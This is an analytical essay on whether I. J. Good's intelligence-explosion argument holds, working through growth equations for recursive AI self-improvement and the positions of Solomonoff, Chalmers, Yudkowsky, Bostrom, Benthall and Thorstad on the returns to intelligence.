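Whether returns to intelligence stay high enough for an explosion depends on what counts as an explosion, which Good did not specify. He did not separate the questions of how high machine intelligence can go, how fast it gets there, and whether its growth accelerates. Answering one does not settle the others, since machine intelligence could rise without limit but only over millennia, or rise quickly for a year and then stop.

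Later writers have used Good's phrase for different combinations of these. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) defines an intelligence explosion as "rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level", which covers both height and speed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) require AI capabilities to "go to infinity in finite time". They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up without anyone supplying more human researchers or computing power. Good's conclusion could therefore be true under Hutter's definition but false under theirs.

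A formula can state the returns premise exactly. Let I stand for machine intelligence, and suppose for now that a number can measure it. Let f(I) be the rate at which machines of intelligence I raise it further, allowing for both the size of each improvement and the time it takes. The time needed to get from the first ultraintelligent machine, at I₀, to some much higher level H is then

T = ∫ dI / f(I), taken from I₀ to H

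The integral adds up the time machines spend on each small stretch of the climb. For a given H and a given deadline, the returns premise is true if T is shorter than the deadline. If progress stops at a ceiling below H, machines never reach H and the premise is false. The condition does not require progress to speed up.

### Three kinds of growth

The simplest assumption about f is that it is a power of I:

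dI/dt = c × I^a

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence increases. The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent a measures how strongly the rate responds to the machines' intelligence. When I doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^a.

If a is below 1, intelligence grows as a power of time, eventually in proportion to t^(1/(1−a)). An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, for example, and an exponent of ½ gives growth in proportion to t². Growth never stops, but in percentage terms it keeps slowing down. If a equals 1, growth is exponential, so intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and intelligence passes every finite level before the time

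t* = 1 / ((a − 1) × c × I₀^(a−1))

Here are the three cases with I₀ = 1 and c = 1 per year:

| Years | a = ½ | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | |

After six months, the first two columns agree to one decimal place and the third is only slightly ahead, so it is hard to infer the exponent from early growth.

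The pace can vary greatly even when the returns stay the same. Yudkowsky illustrates returns on intelligence with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same multiplication factor on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

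A constant multiplication factor produces only exponential growth, the case where a equals 1. This is true even in a nuclear weapon, where Yudkowsky puts the factor at perhaps 2.3. People call that an explosion, so defining an explosion as growth that reaches infinity in finite time is stricter than ordinary usage, and probably stricter than what Good meant.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must eventually limit growth in the third case. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a literal infinity, but he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that an enormous change could come first. A distant ceiling would still allow an explosion. If the growth rate in the a = 2 column is multiplied by (1 − I/1,000), growth dies away as intelligence approaches 1,000. Intelligence then passes 100 after 363 days, 500 after 367 and 999 after 370. It still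 rises nearly a thousandfold, and nine tenths of that rise comes in the last week. With a ceiling of 2 there would be no explosion, and the height of the ceiling can't be worked out from the exponent.

### The research equation

The exponent a lumps together everything that happens between one machine and its successor. Economists who study research split it into parts that they can try to measure separately. Their usual equation, applied to AI, is

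dA/dt = k × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the effectiveness of AI software, E is research effort, and k is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues measure A by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability, so A doubles when the computing power needed halves. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods of fitting it to data, including data on software.

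The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people, or machines, work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If the researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

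When β is positive, a fixed research effort produces ever slower percentage growth. To keep the growth rate constant while A doubles, E^λ must rise by a factor of 2^β, so E must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). In steady growth, A therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that returns are 1 if doubling the inputs doubles the output, and 2 if it quadruples the output. In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles in step with current effort, so r is the same for either measure.

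Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If software that is twice as effective lets the same computers do twice as much research, E is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Better software supplies more research effort, which raises the growth rate, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which lowers it. The first effect is larger if λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to r being greater than 1. This is the same threshold as in the simpler equation, with a equal to 1 + λ − β.

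### An example with doubling times

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is ½ and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so the second doubling takes 12/1.41, or about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, then β is 2, and each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
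|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| First ten together | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |

With r = 2, the infinite series of doublings adds up to 12/(1 − 1/√2), or about 41 months. The first ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as effective, and all the rest would have to happen in the last month or so. Some limit that the equation leaves out would constrain growth long before the series finished.

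Growth just above the threshold of r = 1 is at first similar to growth just below it. The first ten doublings take 7.7 years with r = 1.1, where growth speeds up, and 14.5 years with r = 0.9, where it slows down. Both cases produce a thousandfold improvement within fifteen years, and a person living through the first few doublings could hardly tell them apart.

How much time people have to react depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on r. If r is 2 but the first doubling takes a century, the whole series of doublings takes 341 years. If r is 0.5 but the first doubling takes a week, the software becomes 32 times as effective in 31 weeks.

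The example also assumes that doubling software effectiveness doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, growth speeds up if r multiplied by two elasticities is greater than 1. The first elasticity is the percentage increase in AI capabilities when software effectiveness rises by 1%, and the second is the percentage increase in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%. Even with r = 2, growth would slow down if a 1% improvement in software added less than half a percent to research effort.

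The parameter r measures how much software improves when research effort increases, whoever supplies the effort. Good's argument also depends on how much more research a more intelligent machine would get done, so r alone does not measure the returns to intelligence. Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research, but that history includes no designers far more intelligent than humans.

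The elasticities can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half the original amount. Training efficiency would therefore double, then stop improving until somebody improved the other process.

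### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had trained as a physicist and worked on mechanising inductive inference, appears to have been the first to write growth equations of this kind for AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the price of computing and not the quality of software. Let N be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. His two equations are

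dN/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × N

In the first equation, spending adds artificial scientists to the community, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a community of the original size doubles the computing power that a dollar buys every four years, the rate Solomonoff thought held at the time, and a community twice as large doubles it every two years.

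N becomes infinite in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. This takes about 4½ years if each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, about 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and about 21½ years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

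Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He also noted that his result depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He said there was only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend.

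That assumption amounts to setting β to 0 in the research equation. Each doubling is then as easy as the last, so r is infinite and there are no diminishing returns to prevent an explosion. If improvements do get harder, so that the growth rate of x is 0.173 × N / x^β, an explosion is no longer guaranteed. Dividing one equation by the other shows that N eventually grows in proportion to x^((1+β)/2), so the growth rate of x varies as x^((1−β)/2). Growth then keeps speeding up only if β is below 1, which is again the condition that r exceeds 1, since λ is 1 in this model.

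### Thinking faster and thinking better

Solomonoff's artificial scientists speed up research by being numerous, and they need not be cleverer than human ones. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion and argues that it need not be an intelligence explosion. His example is Yudkowsky's 1996 version of Solomonoff's idea. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. The whole series takes four years. But the later machines may differ from the first only in speed, in which case the first could have had all the same ideas given more time.

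Hutter considers how speed affects an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, and its decisions should improve. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. For a designer of machines, the new information would include the results of the experiments Good thought necessary.

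He also describes a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy is easy to learn, and once the players have found it, faster computers cannot make them play better. That world could have a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion.

Speed alone might still produce most of what Good expected. If machines did a thousand years' worth of competent human research in one year, people would have little reason to keep inventing things. The difference between faster and better thinking matters more for how far the process can go. If each new machine were only faster than the last, progress would stall at the first problem that human-level thinkers could not solve in any length of time. Machines that thought better might get past it.

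The research equation accounts for researchers' speed much more easily than their quality. Twice as many researchers, or researchers who work twice as fast, count as roughly twice the effort, but there is no obvious way to calculate how many ordinary researchers equal a cleverer one. Solomonoff reconsidered this point in a note added to his paper. He argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas people have to put them into words. If he was right, counting machines by their computing power understates their contribution.

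Yudkowsky complains that models of technological speedup leave out minds more intelligent than any human, and he quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg that found the same gap. Sandberg thought this might be the hardest part to model, since it seems to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least setting bounds on them. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, but they hope to avoid the problem by measuring how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI, without first explaining why. But such a measurement covers only the machines that exist at the time.

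### Whether intelligence has a scale

All these equations represent intelligence, or something close to it, as a number, and changing the scale can change the exponent a, just as it turned the halving gains in the earlier example into repeated doublings. If I doubles every year, a is 1, but the logarithm of I grows linearly, so using the logarithm as the measure of intelligence makes a equal to 0.

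Whether intelligence becomes infinite can even depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily and reaches 1, the level of perfect play, at time 1. If someone measures intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, the score goes to infinity at time 1, though the program's play is the same. He finds the original scale more plausible, since perfect play seems only a little better than almost perfect play.

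Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed a general scale in 2007, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, averages an agent's expected performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. On this scale there is a most intelligent possible agent, though no real computer could run it. Hutter grants that, at face value, a maximum score of 1 would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But he doubts that this settles the question, because among agents close to the maximum, a tiny difference in score might determine which of them survives or holds power. He also admits that nobody knows where people fall on the scale. If they are near the bottom, machines could far surpass them before reaching the limit.

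Researchers who estimate r face the same problem. Erdil and colleagues point out that when X measures efficiency in some field, it may be unclear whether the research equation applies to X, its logarithm or its exponential. Their rule is to choose the version that eventually grows exponentially when research effort grows exponentially. For the chess program Stockfish, they measure progress by how much less computing the program needs to play at a given standard. This quantity has a natural unit, so a halving means the same thing however chess ratings are interpreted.

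Measuring software by the computing it saves removes part of the difficulty, because intelligence is then only an intermediate step in the calculation and its scale cancels out. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises a capability score by 2%, and that a 1% higher score adds 0.4% to research effort. The software improvement then adds 0.8% to research effort. If every score is replaced by its square, the first figure becomes 4% and the second 0.2%, but their product is still 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that the value of each elasticity depends on how one scales capabilities, but the product that determines whether software progress speeds up does not.

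However, the result is about software effectiveness, while Good's conclusion was about intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow that software could keep improving faster and faster while the abilities of the resulting systems approached a ceiling. They also show that the narrow capabilities that help with AI research can accelerate without the broad ones that matter elsewhere. A single number for intelligence cannot represent that difference. Good's definition allows for it, because an ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but it gives no rule for combining progress in some activities with stagnation in others.

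Good's argument doesn't depend entirely on having a defensible numerical scale for intelligence. The formula for T makes sense without one if H stands for a named ability, such as designing a working fusion power station in an afternoon, since changing the scale doesn't change the date on which the first machine with that ability appears. One can still ask whether machines will ever reach H, and how soon after the first ultraintelligent machine. But without a scale, it is meaningless to say that intelligence itself rises ever faster, since that requires comparing the sizes of different improvements. Someone who has seen machines pass three such milestones also can't calculate when they will pass the fourth without some measure of how much harder it is.

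## The view that the argument holds once a premise about returns is added

Several writers accept Good's conclusion and try to supply the premise he left out, about the returns to intelligence. Chalmers states it most explicitly. Yudkowsky looks for evidence of it in human evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, models a machine's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. All three think the returns could well be high enough for an explosion, though none of them treats this as certain.

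### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers starts lower than Good. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
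3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". Good's famous passage corresponds to the third premise, although his ultraintelligent machine is well past the threshold for AI+.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people should be able to copy the workings of the brain in software. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

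The second premise covers the interval for which Good offered only his guess about doubling the cost. Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Extending such a method produces AI+ by definition, so the premise depends on whether AI will come from a method of this kind. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. But programmers can improve almost any program, and they can refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers stressed that a small extension is enough here and that the third premise doesn't rely on extendibility.

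The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine the other can design. If humans design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine in the series is more than 100 times as intelligent as the humans. If the first machine is twice as intelligent as its designers, the seventh is more than 100 times as intelligent as they are.

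The thesis rules out the series in which scores rise from 200 to 250 to 275 and never reach 300. In that series, the first machine is twice as intelligent as the best human but can design a machine at most 1.25 times as intelligent as itself.

The table sets Chalmers's additions beside the six steps missing from Good's passage.

| Missing step | What Chalmers adds |
|---|---|
| (a) A better designer than any human can design a machine better than itself | Humans designed the first such machine, so a better designer can improve on it |
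| (b) "Better" means better at designing machines | The argument can use any ability that improves in step with the capacity to create systems that have it |
| (c) The same holds at every later design step | The proportionality thesis |
| (d) The gains add up to something very large | Each machine exceeds its designer by at least a fixed ratio |
| (e) The design steps come quickly | The machines run on hardware much faster than the brain |
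| (f) The machine, or its owners, would carry the steps out | A condition: "absent defeaters" |

Chalmers's treatment of step (b) also removes the need for a single quantity called intelligence. He uses G for a self-amplifying ability, which could be programming skill, and H for an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The argument then needs a link between the two, so that a large enough rise in G brings a rise in H. An explosion in programming skill that did not improve scientific reasoning would be much less interesting, and Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question.

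Step (e) gets the least support, since a machine that thinks quickly may still have to wait for equipment.

For step (f), Chalmers makes the conclusion conditional on the absence of defeaters instead of trying to prove that the machines or their owners would go ahead. To keep this condition from making the argument trivial, he counts as a defeater only something that stops a system from using an ability it already has. If returns to intelligence fall too low, the system lacks the ability and the argument fails. Chalmers admits that this distinction is blurry for resources. If a machine can't design a successor because it has no computers for experiments, one could say either that it lacks the ability or that circumstances prevent it from using the ability. On the second description, his conclusion holds even though no explosion takes place.

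### Whether the proportionality thesis has support of its own

Adding the proportionality thesis makes the argument valid, but the thesis comes close to containing the conclusion, because anyone who grants it for every machine in the series has granted the explosion. It is not circular, though, because it is also a claim about a single design step. Researchers could in principle test it on two designers of different ability without knowing how the series ends.

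Chalmers offers a comparison of this kind between Alan Turing and an average human. He argues that the gap in their design ability is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designs "nothing of importance". This is some evidence that returns can be high, at least where a little extra ability lets a designer solve a problem they could not otherwise solve. But nobody has placed Turing, an average person and an early computer on one scale of intelligence, so the example can't show that the gains were proportionate. Turing's computers also didn't design better computers. Finally, the example relates a designer's ability to the value of the product, but the thesis is about the product's intelligence.

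Chalmers also argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that a ceiling lies just above the human level, but it doesn't show that gains stay proportionate, since the intelligence of successive machines could level off far below any ceiling. He adds that designers can spot a promising design very different from the current one and go straight to it, so they are less likely to get stuck than if they could only make small successive improvements.

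If all this fails, he relies on speed. He asks readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and says that this would be close to an explosion even if the being's methods were no better than ours. But faster thinking would have shortened only part of the work of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom notes that the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom were construction workers or building operators.

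Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for some type of system that people can build, for one size of gain, and for as many steps as it takes to reach AI++. This is a much weaker claim than proportionality without limit, so showing that returns must eventually diminish does not refute it.

Chalmers says that doubting the thesis is "perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to resist". In 2012 he answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper and expressed "mild disappointment" that none had concentrated on the thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close, objecting that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each machine to beat its designer by a minimum amount. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep meeting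 that requirement.

In the same reply, Chalmers passes on a parody of Good by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, though hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually hold the pupils back. A defender of Good can answer that machines are easier to improve than brains. But the parody has almost exactly the same form as Good's passage, so if the original is more believable, it is because of facts about machine design that Good did not state.

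### Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky agrees with Chalmers about which premise the argument depends on, but he thinks the useful question is how much intelligence an AI gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself, and whether it can keep reinvesting those gains. He treats this as a problem in economics because an investor looks for the improvement that takes the fewest resources and tries to get around obstacles. He wanted each side to write down a curve of returns so that observations could count against it.

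He sketches three cases, using the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics as a metaphor. If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI grows much as the world economy does, through the work of many contributors. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky also thinks Good set the starting point too high. Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human beings, so a designer doesn't have to surpass people at every intellectual activity to produce something very intelligent. He suggests that an explosion would require at most a machine with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on computer science faster than any human and pursuing many lines of work at once. He reasons that if that machine couldn't design something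 better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that an explosion would need considerably less, in which case it could begin before any machine met Good's definition.

His main evidence for high returns is the history of the hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last, evolution should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did. By his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. He acknowledges that fossil species are arbitrary markers, but brain size also rose over time in roughly a straight line or slightly faster.

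Natural selection acted on hominids from outside, at a pace that did not depend on how intelligent they had become. A machine that improves itself would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky concludes that if steady pressure gave steady progress, growing pressure should give accelerating progress. How fast the machine improves depends heavily on the shape of the historical curve. If intelligence rises in proportion to the total effort invested, and a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, growth is exponential. If intelligence rises only with the square root of total effort, the same feedback makes growth linear.

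The growth of hominid brains is further evidence about returns. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking is worth little, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew, so both extra thinking and extra brain tissue must have brought worthwhile returns. Yudkowsky says that this reveals very little about how large those returns were.

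However, selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to compete more with their wits, and the stronger pressure could have hidden the rising difficulty of further gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would nearly always have died out, so he infers that the benefit of each successful mutation can't have fallen very far.

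However, this calculation is about fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. If hominids chose the cleverest mates available, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals would have brought a disproportionate reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that any such effect should lower estimates of how much the same mutations would benefit a machine.

Some of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from acquiring language, a one-time change that let people accumulate knowledge over centuries. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly past this threshold, since they cannot copy whole skills from one mind to another as machines might, but he offers no measurement to settle the point.

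The evolutionary record is also subject to a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history, so the record could make a very improbable process look easy. Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. Under its assumptions, extremely improbable steps should be spaced roughly evenly through the history of a planet where all of them happened. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to be one of those intervals, so the selection effect does little to weaken this part of his evidence.

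A larger gap remains because the record stops at the human level and Good's explosion begins above it. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point, especially as human minds are badly designed in many ways. Most people, for example, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. His presumption is reasonable, but natural selection was the same unintelligent process throughout. Its history is evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind, and it includes no case of a designer becoming more intelligent. The returns premise therefore needs a further assumption, that a more intelligent designer works correspondingly faster or better, which is close to Chalmers's thesis.

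### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom separates these two matters, the designer's ability and the difficulty of the problem:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort applied to a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Bostrom defines recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement, as the inverse of its response to effort. The equation is therefore true by definition, and anyone who knew the effort and the rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance. Whether an explosion follows depends entirely on what one claims about optimization power and recalcitrance.

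Bostrom expects optimization power to rise, because a machine that reaches the human level will attract more money and researchers and will later contribute to its own improvement. He calls the point where it contributes more than everyone else together the "crossover". After that, an increase in the machine's capability brings a proportional increase in the effort going into improving it. This proportionality is again an assumption about how much more a better designer gets done.

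In his illustration, outside effort is constant and the system's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, so recalcitrance must be falling as fast as capability rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and capability grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. The first row of the table shows this case. The other two rows change only how recalcitrance behaves after the crossover.

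| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Next doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as capability rises | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13½ years |
| Rises in proportion to capability | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

Every row includes the feedback from the machine's own effort, so the machine's ability to improve itself does not alone determine how fast it improves. Bostrom uses his example only as an illustration and says many other trajectories are possible.

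Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance mostly concern existing resources that a capable enough machine could use. A "hardware overhang" exists if there are already enough computers to run a new human-level program in vast numbers or at great speed. A "content overhang" exists if the machine has yet to read what people have written. Bostrom imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads fast enough to master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He adds that a single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and that finding it might then take the machine from below the human level to far above it.

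Each of these reasons is a claim about the world that could turn out false, so they do more than restate the conclusion. Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, doubted several of them. One asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. That doubt now looks stronger, because developers train large language models on internet text long before the models reach human ability. Another participant noted that overhangs are one-off events. An overhang could carry a machine some distance past the human level, but Good's explosion needs returns that continue after the machine has used it up.

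The history of computing hardware is also weaker evidence of falling recalcitrance than Bostrom assumes in his illustration. He says a doubling every 18 months roughly matches the historical record, and supposes that constant effort produced it. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points to the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as an industry's total output accumulates. In many industries production doubles faster than costs halve. Steady progress may therefore reflect rapidly growing effort, in which case recalcitrance need not have fallen.

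Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff (hours, days or weeks) or a medium one looked more likely than a slow one (many years or decades). He could not exclude a slow takeoff, partly because the first human-level machine might already be running on supercomputers that would be expensive to duplicate.

### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall of the University of California, Berkeley, disputes the claim about recalcitrance. In his model, recalcitrance and optimization power both rise linearly with intelligence, so the ratio between them approaches a constant and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. Benthall is wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, and that recalcitrance may rise again after an initial fall. They disagree about how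 soon and how steeply it rises.

To get evidence on that, Benthall examines prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs. He models a machine that starts with a set of prior beliefs and updates them as data come in. It can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to revise its prior beliefs without new data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concludes that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own program, and that obtaining hardware and data may become harder as it grows.

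Benthall's argument is stronger against a machine working in isolation than against the one Good described, which could acquire equipment and design successors that have more of it. Perfect calculation is a limit for every predictor, but Benthall does not estimate how far below that limit the first ultraintelligent machine would be. He says his argument is not decisive. It does add a reason, independent of anyone's view about an explosion, to think that returns to better algorithms alone will eventually run out.

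### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later defenders have divided the returns premise into parts. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, designs better chips, or produces more chips. Each loop has its own time lag. Someone can therefore expect high returns from software but doubt that they will continue once progress depends on new factories, or hold the opposite view.

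The most dramatic case that Chalmers considers adds a 10% gain in intelligence at every design step to Yudkowsky's 1996 example, in which each machine works twice as fast as the last. Ord argues that growth of this kind would probably end once people or machines could shorten the steps no further. If no step can take less than a month, for example, the machines' intelligence ends up growing by 10% a month, or roughly tripling every year. That is still very fast, but their intelligence never becomes infinite.

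According to Ord, much recent modelling still leaves out researchers whose own intelligence is rising, a gap Sandberg noted in 2010. The AI systems in these models become more efficient and therefore more numerous, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He considers this something of a lower bound, because the systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that gave better returns.

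## The view that returns to intelligence run down

Chalmers regretted in 2012 that none of his critics had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, does so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He gives five reasons, and the one with the most evidence is that good ideas become harder to find.

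### Fishing in a pond that nobody restocks

Thorstad compares research to fishing. The fish in shallow water that take the bait readily are caught first, and the deeper, warier ones that remain take longer to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Jack Scannell and colleagues, who compiled the drug figures in 2012, attributed part of the decline in approvals per dollar to regulators' growing caution.

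The example closest to machine design comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To count researchers, they divided the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. By this measure, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They found a similar pattern across the American economy, where research productivity halved about every 13 years.

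Thorstad argues that handing the research to machines would not stop the decline, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. He allows one exception. Human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines are good at mastering large bodies of knowledge. Apart from this, he thinks even a slow decline would become severe over many design steps. If each step needs 10% more research than the one before, for example, the fiftieth needs about 107 times as much as the first.

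### If the number of researchers grows

Falling productivity per researcher is compatible with an explosion if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of transistors needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before, and each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of transistors, which corresponds to an r of about 5. When machines do the research, growth speeds up if r is above 1. Thorstad cites the eighteenfold rise in research effort as a warning, but that rise is small compared with the roughly three-millionfold improvement it accompanied.

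The number of human chip designers could not have kept growing forever, because there are only so many people to train. A company whose researchers were AIs could run more copies of them whenever it got more computers or made the software more efficient. The fishing analogy leaves out this growth in the number of researchers. When fish become harder to catch, the total catch falls only if the number of boats grows too slowly to compensate.

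The figure for chips does not apply directly to Good's machines, because transistor counts do not measure intelligence and a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research. The semiconductor industry also drew on decades of work in physics and chemistry that its own research budgets leave out, so the true returns were probably lower than 5.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

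One slow part of a job can limit even a large workforce. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If designers eliminate nine tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't shorten the rest, the algorithm becomes ten times as fast and then stops improving. Hardware production also has slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Thorstad finds it implausible that all these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

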